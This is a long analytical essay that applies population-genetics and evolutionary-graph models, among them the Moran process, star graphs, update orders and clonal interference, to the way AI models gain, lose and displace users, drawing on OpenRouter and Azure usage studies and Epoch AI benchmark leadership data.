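A release from a large provider has thousands of users on its first day, so it runs almost no risk of dying out by chance, even if each user brings in only slightly more than one other (middle column). The single starting copy fairly describes a fine-tune that an unknown developer uploads to Hugging Face, whose survival depends heavily on chance.

A large launch protects a variant only against independent losses. If a rival appears or the provider raises the price, b falls or d rises for all users at once. With b = 0.9 and d = 1, the expected number of adoptions falls from 1,000 to about 370 after ten time units and about 7 after fifty. The outcome then depends on whether b exceeds d, and chance has little effect.

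### What biologists know about growing populations

Population geneticists have long studied populations that change in size. Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, calculated the fixation probability of beneficial mutations in populations that grow or shrink exponentially, level off at a ceiling, or change size once. For growth that levels off, *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* gives their result as

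P ≈ 2sK(s + g) / (sK + gN₀),

where s is the variant's advantage, g the population's growth rate, N₀ its size when the variant appears and K its ceiling. The approximation holds for large populations with s and g below 0.1. Take s = 0.02, g = 0.05 and a ceiling of one million. A variant that appears when the population is at 100,000 takes over with probability 0.11. If it appears when the population is already full, the formula reduces to Haldane's 2s, or 0.04.

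Early arrival helps because individuals in a growing population leave more than one offspring on average, so a rare variant is less likely to vanish. But the population in this formula eventually stops growing, and the variant still has to displace the rest of the population to reach fixation.

In that calculation, the population's size follows a set course. In later work, including Parsons and Quince (2007), the size changes dynamically, according to *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* examines populations whose total size depends on which types they contain. Similarly, an AI model that attracts people who had not used AI before would make the market's size depend on which models were in it.

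### What happened when new models launched

Some of the earliest evidence on whether new models take users from old ones comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025. The figures count tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes.

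In those three months, OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day. When traffic grows this fast, a model's share can fall sharply even if its use stays the same. A model that handled 10 billion tokens a day throughout would have gone from about 20 per cent of the traffic to about 4 per cent.

Fradkin looked at usage around three launches:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet.** Anthropic released it on 24 February. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose. There was no obvious change for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B.
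- **Gemini 2.0 Flash.** Google fully released this fast, cheap model on 5 February. It soon had more traffic than any of the comparable models in the analysis, and none of them dropped as it rose.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released an experimental version on 25 March. Use rose quickly, with no obvious fall elsewhere, but Google capped how much developers could use the free version, so the early figures say little about what it would have displaced without the cap.

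If N were fixed, the tokens that went to Gemini 2.0 Flash would have had to come from other models. In Fradkin's interpretation, the model expanded the market.

The comparison assumes, as Fradkin states, that nothing else affected demand as strongly at the time of a launch, and that the launch did not draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. If a developer who had been paying OpenAI directly joined OpenRouter to try Gemini, OpenRouter's figures would show market growth even though OpenAI had lost a customer. The data also exclude use through ChatGPT and other providers' own apps, and programming and character chat are overrepresented. The lack of a visible drop is a weak test in a market that grew fivefold, because a rival whose traffic stayed level may have lost growth it would otherwise have had.

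Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) superseded Fradkin's preliminary study with *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which extends the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and adds records of how firms use models on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. They again found no immediate displacement by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found a second such case. In late August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that was free in the coding tool Roo Code. Within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic, yet use of the other top models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, continued on its earlier trend.

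Demirer and colleagues also report that xAI gained substantial market share from Google and Anthropic after this launch. The two findings are compatible, because when total traffic grows, rivals' shares can fall even if their own traffic doesn't. The Moran process can't represent this case, because N is fixed and a smaller share always means fewer individuals.

Other launches look more like competition. Over the longer period, use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 chat model levelled off as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share, though there was no sudden change when it was released. The clearest displacement was on Azure, where the share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so OpenAI was probably replacing its own older models, as Anthropic did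 with Claude.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they started using a model and tracked how many stayed active. About 40 per cent of those who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, as were a similar proportion of those who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. If users left at a constant rate, 40 per cent after five months would mean d ≈ 0.18 a month. A model would then need about 18 new adoptions a month for every 100 current users to keep its numbers steady.

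According to Demirer and colleagues, every monthly group of Gemini 2.0 Flash users had poor retention, and the model's share of traffic was negligible by December 2025. The model started with far too many users to disappear by chance, but it declined anyway.

### Several models per user

The Moran process gives each individual exactly one type, but Fradkin found that popular applications multi-home, using several models at once. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most traffic, Gemini 2.5 Pro was second, and several other models had substantial use. The chat applications SillyTavern and Shapes Inc each used a different mix.

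However, an application can have thousands of users, each of whom might use a single model. The Azure records follow individual firms, which is closer to the level at which someone chooses a model. The share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to slightly more than half by mid-2025. But most firms with several models sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Their figures probably understate multi-homing, because a firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as having one model.

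Surveys of large companies suggest much more multi-homing, but many of them come from investors in AI companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives in which 81 per cent of enterprises used three or more model families. Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, has a stake in OpenAI. Another survey found that only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the past year, which Costa takes to mean that enterprises add providers and rarely replace them. Menlo Ventures, which published that survey, is an investor in Anthropic and so has an interest in evidence that customers seldom leave their provider.

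The 81 per cent also covers models in testing, so a company that tried three families and relied on one would count. Costa mentions an independent panel of roughly 1,000 companies, about 85 per cent of which used OpenAI and about 55 per cent Anthropic. These shares total 140 per cent, so at least 40 per cent of the companies used both. Using more than one provider is therefore common, but the panel figures don't show how evenly companies divided their use.

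Most firms on Azure can reasonably be described as having one main model plus some trials. Trials are cheap, and a firm can add one without dropping another model. When a firm changes its main model, though, the new one replaces the old. A Moran process with firms as the individuals could therefore describe the competition to be the main model, but not the spread of trials.

### Do scarce resources restore a fixed N?

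The natural objection is that only the weights are nearly free to copy, while running a model takes chips that someone has to pay for. People also have limited time to try new models, and an application usually has one default. On this view, rapid growth only postpones competition among variants for places.

The branching process can include a cap, K, on the total number of adoptions, T. Suppose that new adoptions become rarer as the market fills, so that each variant gains adoptions at rate b(1 − T/K) and loses them at rate d. A variant then grows only while T is below K(1 − d/b). With d = 1, a variant with b = 1.2 stops growing when the market is one-sixth full, and one with b = 1.5 stops at one-third. The second variant therefore pushes the total past one-sixth, which makes the first shrink until only the second remains. Two variants with equal rates would drift as in a Moran population.

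This requires both variants to draw on the same limit. If one serves translators and the other programmers, and each group has its own limit, both survive. OpenRouter's traffic is consistent with separate limits. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of the models' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 when one model has the entire market. The index was close to 8,000 for translation, about what shares of 89 and 11 per cent would give, and much lower for the whole platform. Translation alone might therefore look close to fixation, even though no model dominates the market as a whole.

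The number of chips is fixed at any moment, and a chip busy with one model can't serve another. The number of running copies can still vary, because some models need more chips than others. If a large model needs eight chips per copy and a small one needs one, 1,000 chips can hold 125 copies of the large model or 1,000 of the small one. Capacity also grows over time. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and any firm with enough chips can download an open model's weights and start serving it.

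A chip shortage hurts the provider's own models. Demirer and colleagues found signs that responses slow down as a provider's traffic rises, and Fradkin suggests that capacity constraints may limit how much of the market one provider can capture. In a Moran population, a variant's odds of gaining rather than losing a place don't depend on how common it is, but a provider short of chips finds it harder to grow as it gets bigger, which makes fixation less likely. The chip supply is most like a fixed N inside a single firm, where the provider decides which models get fewer chips.

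A company's AI budget may be fixed for a year, so that money spent on one model is unavailable for another, but the total changes over several years. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about 50 per cent. Costa reports that 79 per cent of enterprises overran their AI budgets in the past year, so even the annual limit is not strict. Each dollar also buys more, since the lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Budgets look more like the growing populations of Otto and Whitlock, in which a newcomer has a better chance of fixation than under a fixed N.

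Default settings are the closest match to the Moran process. If an application has one default model, a new default has to replace the old one, and the number of defaults changes only when applications appear or close. The Moran process could be a fair model of a small group of coding tools that copied one another's choice. But a tool's developer usually chooses the default after testing models or negotiating with a provider. The free offer on Roo Code, for instance, was part of xAI's effort to win over coding applications. In a negotiated deal, a model's chance of selection isn't proportional to its fitness times the number of defaults it already holds.

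**Attention.** By December 2025 OpenRouter had listed 651 models, far more than any developer could test. Limited attention makes it harder for an unknown variant to gain its first users, which lowers b while the variant is rare. It matters less after that, because an application can keep sending requests to a model that nobody is thinking about. Attention also doesn't divide into equal places. One article can introduce a model to thousands of readers at once, and a developer who tries a new model may keep using the old one.

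### Extinction can be reversed

In both the Moran process and the branching process, a type that reaches zero stays there. For AI models, a share of zero means only that nobody is currently using the variant. As long as someone still has the weights, a provider can start serving them again, as OpenAI did when it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT days after withdrawing it in August 2025.

New users can also find a stored model without hearing about it from a current user. Suppose they do so at a constant rate m, regardless of how many users the variant has. When b is below d, the number of users then settles into a steady distribution with mean m/(d − b), and the variant has no users for a fraction (1 − b/d)^(m/b) of the time. For example, a variant with b = 0.9 and d = 1 would be certain to die out without these arrivals, but with m = 0.5 it has five users on average and none about 28 per cent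 of the time.

Some evidence suggests that users return to models they have left. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, around the third month for those who adopted DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 and around the second month for those who adopted a version of DeepSeek V3 in July. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried alternatives and found DeepSeek a better fit. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the text of the requests, and a price change or an intermittent project would produce the same pattern. Under any of these explanations, a user's departure isn't a death in Moran's sense, because the user can return.

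How permanently a model is withdrawn depends on who holds its weights. Nobody can recall an open model's files, but for most closed models, the creator alone decides whether anyone can use them again.

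## Who replaces whom on model hubs and routers

The naive mapping put a model hub or router at the centre of a star graph, which nearly doubled a slightly better model's chance of taking over. This follows only if variants on a hub replace one another as the star model requires.

### What a link would be

An evolutionary graph has to show which model each copy replaces, but the family trees on Hugging Face record only ancestry. When a developer fine-tunes a model and uploads the result, the original stays on the platform, and other developers can keep fine-tuning it.

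The centre of a star also holds one individual at a time. On a star of 100 vertices, about 99 of every 100 copies land on the centre, and each replaces the individual there. A model hub stores every variant at once, so uploading one doesn't remove another.

Downloading a model from a hub doesn't replace another model, since a developer can keep the old one on the same disk. In a star graph, the outer vertices can reach each other only through the centre, but developers also hear about models from colleagues and can buy access directly from a provider.

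A router looks more promising, because a request sent to Claude usually doesn't also go to Gemini. But the router stays connected to both and can send the next request to Gemini. The models compete for requests without removing each other from the router.

### Places that only one model can hold

Some things on a hub are scarce. An application usually has one default model, and a ranking has only one first position. Each of these positions could be a vertex, and the variant holding it would be the individual.

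Suppose 99 applications each have a default model, and a hub recommends one model on its front page. Developers copy the recommendation when they change their default, and the hub bases its recommendation on what applications use. This is a star graph of 100 nodes with the recommendation at its centre.

Whether a model hub behaves like the star in the theory depends on how it picks the model it recommends. In the theory, the centre copies one outer vertex at a time, so a newcomer with r = 1.1 that is the default in one of 99 applications supplies the next recommendation with probability 1.1/99.1, or about 0.011. If the hub recommends the most widely used model, that probability is zero. The newcomer then never spreads, however good it is, because it needs the recommendation to reach the further applications that would win it the recommendation. A list sorted by recent growth would favour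 newcomers, because one extra application doubles the use of a model that had one.

Ranking positions are also less exclusive than defaults, because a model that loses first position usually drops to second, where people still see it. Default settings are therefore better candidates for vertices.

### Release first or retirement first

Evolutionary graph theory has two standard rules for the order of events in a step.

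Under Birth-death updating, an individual is chosen to reproduce from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness. Its copy then replaces one of its neighbours at random. The AI equivalent is a new release replacing an incumbent model as a default while the incumbent is still available.

Under death-Birth updating, a randomly chosen individual dies, and one of its neighbours fills the vacancy with probability proportional to fitness. The AI equivalent is a model's retirement, after which each developer picks a replacement from the models they know. OpenAI retires models by age, which fits random death fairly well because age is not a measure of quality.

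The capital letter marks the event in which fitness counts, which is birth under both rules. Under Birth-death updating, every individual in the population competes to reproduce, while under death-Birth updating only the neighbours of the vacancy compete to fill it.

The order of birth and death hardly matters in an unstructured population, but on a star graph it can reverse the result. With N = 100 and r = 1.1, a newcomer takes over an unstructured population with probability 0.091 under Birth-death updating and 0.090 under death-Birth updating.

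### The star under both orders

*Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes* (2020) derives formulas for the chance of takeover on a star graph under each rule and from each starting place. With 100 vertices and r = 1.1, the chances are as follows.

| Where the newcomer starts | Birth-death | death-Birth |
|---|---|---|
| An outer vertex | 0.172 | 0.0058 |
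| The centre | 0.0019 | 0.523 |
| A random vertex (average) | 0.170 | 0.011 |
| Unstructured population, for comparison | 0.091 | 0.090 |

Under Birth-death updating, an outer vertex is a safe place for a newcomer to start because only the centre's occupant can replace it there. That occupant reproduces in about one step in 100, and its copy lands on the newcomer's vertex one time in 99. The newcomer is about 109 times as likely to win the centre as to lose its own place. Each time it holds the centre, though, it has only a 1 in 91 chance, as calculated above, of placing a copy on an outer vertex. Multiplying 109 by 1/91 gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 that it gains a second outer vertex before losing its only one. These odds approach r² = 1.21 as the star grows, which explains the r² in the star's formula.

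Under death-Birth updating, the centre's occupant fills every vacancy on an outer vertex, because the centre is that vertex's only neighbour. Fitness matters only when the centre falls vacant, which happens in about one step in 100. A newcomer on an outer vertex then competes with 98 others for the centre. The newcomer is also as likely to die in any step as the centre's occupant is, so its probability of reaching the centre before dying is only about 0.011.

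A newcomer that starts at the centre fills every outer vacancy with a copy of itself until it dies. By then its copies hold about half the outer places on average, so they make up about half the candidates to succeed it.

Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, give the death-Birth average over all starting places as

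ρ = [((N − 1)r + 1) / (N(r + 1))] × [1/N + r/(N + 2r − 2)].

The left-hand bracket, 0.523, is the chance that a variant at the centre takes over. The right-hand bracket, 0.021, is the chance that it starts at the centre plus the chance that it starts outside and gets there. Their product is 0.011, barely above the 0.010 for a variant with no advantage. The star nearly doubles a better model's chance of takeover under one update order but removes almost all of its advantage under the other.

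### Random graphs and the limits of amplification

The star is an extreme case, so Hindersin and Traulsen (2015) tested more ordinary networks in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*. They generated random graphs of up to 14 vertices, including each possible link with a fixed probability, and calculated fixation probabilities numerically for five values of r between 0.75 and 1.75. Under Birth-death updating, almost every graph whose vertices differed in temperature was an amplifier. Under death-Birth updating, they found no amplifiers, and nearly all the graphs were suppressors of selection, which lower the fixation probability of better variants and raise that of worse ones. They caution that most graphs differ little from the unstructured case, so many of these effects are weak.

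Influence on a hub often runs one way, so results for random graphs with one-way links are more relevant here than those for graphs with two-way links. Some of the one-way graphs were amplifiers under Birth-death updating, but many were suppressors, and under death-Birth updating almost all were suppressors. One-way links can also create a root, a vertex that can replace others but can't be replaced. If a graph has a single root, only a newcomer that starts there can take over the whole graph, whatever its fitness. A hub is a root if its operator chooses which model to recommend without regard to what applications use. If applications keep copying the hub's recommendation, that model eventually becomes the default in all of them, even if it is the worst one available.

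Tkadlec and colleagues proved that death-Birth amplification has a ceiling on any graph. A newcomer that starts at a random vertex takes over with probability at most

1 − 1/(r + 1),

which is 0.52 at r = 1.1. The large Birth-death amplifiers mentioned earlier have no such limit. The reason for the ceiling is easiest to see on a graph where every vertex has d neighbours. If the newcomer dies before any of its neighbours does, it is extinct. This happens with probability 1/(d + 1), and fitness offers no protection, because deaths ignore it.

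By the same argument, any graph that amplifies under death-Birth updating is a transient amplifier, meaning that it stops amplifying above some value of r. As r increases, the chance of takeover in an unstructured population rises towards 1 − 1/N. On a graph with d neighbours per vertex, it can't exceed 1 − 1/(d + 1), which is lower unless every vertex is linked to every other.

Allen and colleagues found the first transient amplifiers for this order. One of them, the fan, has a hub surrounded by small groups called blades, whose members are strongly linked to each other and very weakly linked to the hub. With many blades of two vertices each, the fixation probability approaches (1 − 1/r³)/2. At r = 1.1 that is 0.124, compared with 0.091 without a network, and the benefit disappears at r ≈ 1.62. The corresponding AI market would consist of pairs of applications that copy each other's default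 and very rarely consult the hub.

Svoboda and colleagues found that a fan of 11 vertices has a lower fixation probability than an unstructured population under Birth-death updating. They then joined a large fan to a large, strong Birth-death amplifier with one very weak link to make a graph that amplifies selection under both Birth-death and death-Birth updating. With 1,001 vertices and r = 1.05, this graph raised the fixation probability by 44 per cent under Birth-death updating and 14 per cent under death-Birth updating.

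It works because the direction in which most copies cross the weak link depends on the order. They go from the part that favours the newcomer under the current order into the other part, so a newcomer that takes over the favourable part usually takes over both.

The two parts must also be the right sizes. A fan multiplies the chance by at most about 1.5 when r is close to 1, so it must contain at least two-thirds of the vertices. The other part must then amplify at least threefold, which rules out a star. Svoboda and colleagues prove that such graphs exist for every large enough population and every r between 1 and 1.2. A model hub is unlikely to develop this structure by accident.

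### Where newcomers start

On a star graph with 100 vertices, a newcomer that starts at an outer vertex is about 90 times as likely to take over as one that starts at the centre under Birth-death updating, but only about one-ninetieth as likely under death-Birth updating. An average over random starting vertices is therefore useful only if newcomers start at random.

*Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* (2018) distinguishes two ways a newcomer can enter a population. Under uniform initialization, it is equally likely to appear at any vertex. Under temperature initialization, it arises during reproduction and appears where the offspring lands, which is more often a hot vertex, meaning one whose occupant is replaced often.

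With temperature initialization on a star graph under Birth-death updating, 99% of newcomers start at the centre. The chance of takeover is 0.0019 from the centre and 0.172 from a leaf, so the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.0019 + 0.01 × 0.172, or about 0.004, far below the 0.091 of an unstructured population. Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015) found the same contrast between uniform and temperature initialization on the star in *Amplifiers of selection*. Under death-Birth updating the two are equivalent, because offspring land where someone has died, and deaths are equally likely everywhere.

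An AI model's starting position depends on its developer. A hub operator that trains its own models can recommend a new one on release day, which puts it at the centre, while an unknown developer may have to begin with a single application. If defaults follow Birth-death updating, the operator gains almost nothing, because the next application to influence the hub overwrites the recommendation. If they follow death-Birth updating, the operator's model has a better than even chance of taking over, compared with about 1 in 170 for the unknown developer's model.

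### Releases and retirements together

Real markets have both releases and retirements. In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) let each step be death-Birth with probability δ and Birth-death otherwise. They report an earlier result by Dew and Overton for stars in which a copy can also replace its own parent. When a newcomer appears at a random vertex, such a star amplifies selection if δ is well below 1/√N and suppresses it if δ is well above 1/√N.

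1/√N is 10 per cent for 100 places and 1 per cent for 10,000, so in a larger market a smaller share of retirements could turn the star into a suppressor. We could estimate δ by recording, for each change of default, whether the old model was still available when the developer switched.

When the two orders are equally likely, the starting place stops mattering for a variant that is exactly as good as the rest. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, prove that its chance is 1/N from any vertex of any graph. Consider a link between a newcomer at u, which has d_u neighbours, and an existing individual at v, which has d_v. The probabilities of a change across this link are:

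| Order | Newcomer takes v | Newcomer loses u |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1/(N·d_u) | 1/(N·d_v) |
| death-Birth | 1/(N·d_v) | 1/(N·d_u) |

With equal weight on both rows, gains and losses cancel on every link, so the expected number of newcomers stays at 1. The actual number eventually reaches 0 or N, so the probability that it reaches N is 1/N.

### Replacers

In both orders, which individual dies does not depend on its type. Pecho and colleagues instead study replacers that always displace an individual of another type if they can, like a firm that markets only to its rivals' customers.

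Targeting helps more as the replacers become more common. With i replacers among equally fit ordinary individuals in an unstructured population of N, the odds that the replacers gain a place rather than lose one are (N − 1)/(N − i). A lone replacer has even odds because everyone else is ordinary, so targeting makes no difference. When replacers hold 90 of 100 places, the odds are 9.9 to 1.

Established replacers are therefore hard to remove. A single ordinary newcomer of equal fitness displaces them with a probability of about 2/e^(N−1). For N = 10, this is about 0.0002, compared with 0.1 when neither side targets the other. In a large population where mutations are rare, replacers dominate in the long run even if they reproduce only about 0.37 times as often as ordinary individuals.

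Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, asked what happens when the newcomer and the established type are both replacers. Every reproduction then changes the count, so with k newcomers in an unstructured population the odds of a loss against a gain are

(N − k) / (k·r).

A lone newcomer with r = 1.1 in a population of ten is about eight times as likely to disappear as to gain a second place. Combining these odds over all values of k gives a sum that the binomial theorem simplifies, and the chance of takeover is

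**ρ = 1 / (1 + 1/r)^(N−1).**

For r = 1.1 and N = 10, the newcomer's chance of taking over is 0.003, compared with 0.148 in the ordinary Moran process. For N = 100, it is about 10^−28. The chance shrinks exponentially with N even when the newcomer is much fitter, which is why Pecho and colleagues call the outcome "survival of the first".

A launch has to be very large to help much, because the odds favour the newcomer only once it holds more than a share 1/(1 + r) of the places, or 48 per cent at r = 1.1. With N = 100, a launch in ten places has practically no chance of takeover here, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary process. The chance is about 0.06 for a launch in 40 places and about 0.68 for one in 50.

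This protection depends on each individual having many neighbours. On a ring, where each has two, a newcomer with r = 1.1 takes over a large population with probability 0.048, about half the ordinary figure. With four neighbours each, the newcomer's chance depends on the layout. In simulations with N = 100 and r = 1.5, it was below 0.2 per cent on a square grid and above 7 per cent on a chain of small clusters. An incumbent that targets rivals is easier to dislodge if developers exchange information with only a few others than if its sellers can reach the whole market.

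Incumbents' protection also depends on their all being of one type. As a step in a proof, Pecho and colleagues consider a population in which every individual is a different, equally fit replacer. Incumbents then displace each other as well as the newcomer, and by symmetry each of the N individuals has a 1/N chance of taking over. A market with many rival models would therefore protect its incumbents much less than one with a single dominant model.

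### Providers that replace their own models and places closed to rivals

A provider's new model often replaces one of its own older models rather than a competitor's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, seems to have taken users mainly from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we count each provider as a type, a release like this barely changes the mix of types in the population.

Suppose a provider's copies go to one of its own places with probability h and otherwise to a place picked at random from the whole market. If its rivals always pick at random, its odds of gaining a place rather than losing one fall from r to r(1 − h). With r = 1.1 and h = 0.1, the odds are 0.99 to 1, so sending one copy in ten to its own places cancels a 10 per cent advantage. If every provider always replaces its own models first, each keeps the same number of places, though the variants in them can turn over completely.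 A count of variants would then show repeated takeovers even though no customer had changed provider.

Rules that shut out rivals protect a place from replacement. For example, a company might allow its staff to use only one provider's models. Its place in the graph then has no incoming links from rivals, although other places can still copy it.

Suppose the incumbent has M places open to rivals and the rest closed, and copies sent to a closed place fail. A newcomer with i places has odds of

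r(M − i) / (N − i)

of gaining rather than losing a place. With N = 100, r = 1.1 and ten closed places, these odds start at 0.99 to 1 and get worse as the newcomer spreads. With one closed place, they favour the newcomer until it holds 89 places, and it could stay near that number for a very long time. But it can never reach fixation, because the closed place remains a source of the old variant.

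Replacers and closed places both protect incumbents, but replacers do so only after they dominate the market, while a closed place is safe from the start. A provider that replaces its own models before its rivals' gets no such protection, because its new copies would otherwise have taken its rivals' places.

### Claims that hold under either order

Brewster and colleagues prove that, for equally good models, the chance of takeover averaged over all starting places is 1/N on any undirected graph and for any mixture of the two update orders. A hub with links in both directions can therefore make takeover more likely from some starting places and less likely from others, but it can't change the average.

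No starting vertex gives an equally good newcomer a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N under both update orders. Svoboda and colleagues prove this by showing that the product of its chances from the same vertex under the two orders never exceeds 1/N². At the centre of a star of 100 vertices, the chance is 1 in 9,802 under Birth-death updating and 1 in 2 under death-Birth updating, and the product is about half of 1/N². So a claim that a model benefits from starting on a hub's front page, or in a small application, is incomplete without the update order.

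Whether a hub helps better models win also depends on the order of birth and death, where newcomers start, and how the hub picks its recommendation. Tkadlec and colleagues showed that their limits on this advantage hold for any fixed share of death-Birth steps above zero, so a hub can make a better model almost certain to win only if no replacement starts with a retirement. Neither order applies to a hub that only stores models for download, because it has no slots for models to compete for.

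## How new variants arise: rate and direction

Using a fixation probability assumes that each new variant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The Moran process also assumes that variants arise by chance rather than by design. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models, because developers release them in quick succession and design them for a purpose.

### One takeover at a time

By Krug's results, takeovers happen one at a time only if the gap between successful newcomers, 1/(N·s·U) generations, is longer than a takeover, about 2 ln(N − 1)/s generations. This rearranges to

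**N·U < 1 / (2 ln(N − 1)).**

The left-hand side is the number of better variants that enter the whole population per generation, including those that drift eliminates. The advantage s cancels because a larger advantage makes takeovers faster and more likely by the same factor. Population size has little effect. A population of 100 can absorb one better variant about every nine generations, and a population of 10,000 can absorb one about every 18.

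To compare this with AI models, we need the length of a generation in months, which in a Moran process is the average lifetime of an individual. OpenRouter's users gave up popular models at a rate of about 0.18 a month, which implies an average stay of about five and a half months. If that is one generation, a model with r = 1.1 would need about 42 years to spread through 100 places, and better models would have to appear at least four years apart.

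Even with a bigger advantage of r = 2, the takeover lasts about 14 generations, or six years. A model that filled every vacancy would still need more than two years, because the last users of the old model have to leave first.

### Clonal interference

When better variants arrive faster than this, they hinder one another's spread. In asexual organisms, two good mutations that arise in different individuals can't end up in the same descendant, so the two lineages compete and at most one can take over. Biologists call this clonal interference, which Gerrish and Lenski (1998) analysed in *The fate of competing beneficial mutations in an asexual population*.

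In a population of 10,000 with no chance effects, variant A starts with one copy and a 5 per cent advantage. On its own, it would hold half the population after about 184 generations and 99 per cent after about 276. If variant B, which has a 10 per cent advantage, appears in generation 100, when A has about 150 copies, A peaks at 43 per cent in generation 192. By generation 250, B has 92 per cent and A has less than 8.

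A was better than the type it was replacing, and it had already survived the risky period when it was rare. It failed because something even better arrived before it had finished. Gerrish and Lenski express this as a correction to the fixation probability:

chance of takeover = (chance of surviving drift) × e^(−λ),

where λ is the expected number of better rivals that arise and survive drift while the variant is spreading. If rivals arise independently, e^(−λ) is the chance that there are none. For a variant with r = 1.1 in a population of 100, the chance of takeover falls from 0.091 to 0.033 when λ is 1, and to 0.005 when λ is 3.

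Competition among advantageous variants most affects those with a small advantage, because they spread slowly and more rivals appear in the meantime. The variants that take over therefore tend to have unusually large advantages. Doubling the number of advantageous variants less than doubles the number of takeovers, because many of the extra ones eliminate each other. So an AI model's disappearance is weak evidence that it was no better than its predecessors.

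### Seven weeks at the top

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks how often better models arrive. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, and Epoch records each release that beats every earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

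The lead has since changed again. According to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page that lists the researcher's publications, GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. All three scored higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, which led the earlier count with 161.3, but Epoch refits the index from time to time, so scores from different editions aren't exactly comparable.

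These new leaders count as arrivals rather than takeovers, because a benchmark record doesn't mean that anyone has switched models. Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader. It calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty range around GPT-5.5 Pro's score is about 12 points wide. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June and missed the lead by 0.3 points, so slightly different benchmarks could have added an 18th leader. Epoch estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would make several leads moderately longer.

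That correction wouldn't close the gap. A model with r = 2 would need six years to take over, and at the recent pace more than 40 new leaders would appear in that time. The index covers 168 models released since January 2023, almost one a week, and only a small minority of them were leaders.

If people only picked up models from one another, no model would get close to fixation before a better one appeared. When a new model replaces an old one within weeks, a provider probably sped up the change, as when OpenAI moved everyone on GPT-4o to a new version at once. For models that spread from user to user, the useful quantities are the highest share a variant reaches and how long it stays near that share. In the example above, A would have a fixation probability of zero once B was established, even though A was the most common variant for a time.

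### When most proposals are for the worse type

In a small part of the market, such as a group of applications whose developers seldom reconsider their default model, newcomers may still be rare enough that the population almost always consists of a single type. An occasional newcomer either disappears or takes over. To study direction, we then only have to track how often the whole population changes from one type to another.

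Call the types A and B. While everyone has A, developers propose B at rate μ_AB, and each proposal takes over with probability ρ_AB. The population therefore changes from A to B at rate μ_AB·ρ_AB, and from B to A at rate μ_BA·ρ_BA. In the long run the two kinds of change must be equally frequent, so the odds of finding B rather than A are

**(μ_AB·ρ_AB) / (μ_BA·ρ_BA).**

Let B be the better type, with relative fitness r. The random walk from the first section gives the ratio of the two fixation probabilities without further algebra. Each additional copy of B adds 1/r times as much to its chance of takeover as the copy before it. The first copy adds ρ_AB. The last copy, which takes B from N − 1 places to N, adds ρ_AB/r^(N−1). That last amount is also the chance that B fails when a single A is left, which is the chance ρ_BA that a lone A takes over. So

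**ρ_AB / ρ_BA = r^(N−1).**

Suppose B is 5 per cent better (r = 1.05), but developers propose A ten times as often, perhaps because A is cheaper to run.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lone better newcomer takes over | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| Chance that a lone worse newcomer takes over | 0.080 | 0.0004 |
| Ratio of the two, r^(N−1) | 1.55 | 125 |
| Odds of the better type after the tenfold bias | 0.155 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
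| Share of time the better type prevails | 13% | 93% |

In the population of ten, the worse type prevails about 87 per cent of the time, even though users prefer the other one. A worse newcomer is nearly as likely to take over as a better one, so the type that developers propose more often usually wins. In the population of 100, a worse newcomer takes over only about once in 2,600 attempts, so proposing the worse type ten times as often isn't enough to make it prevail.

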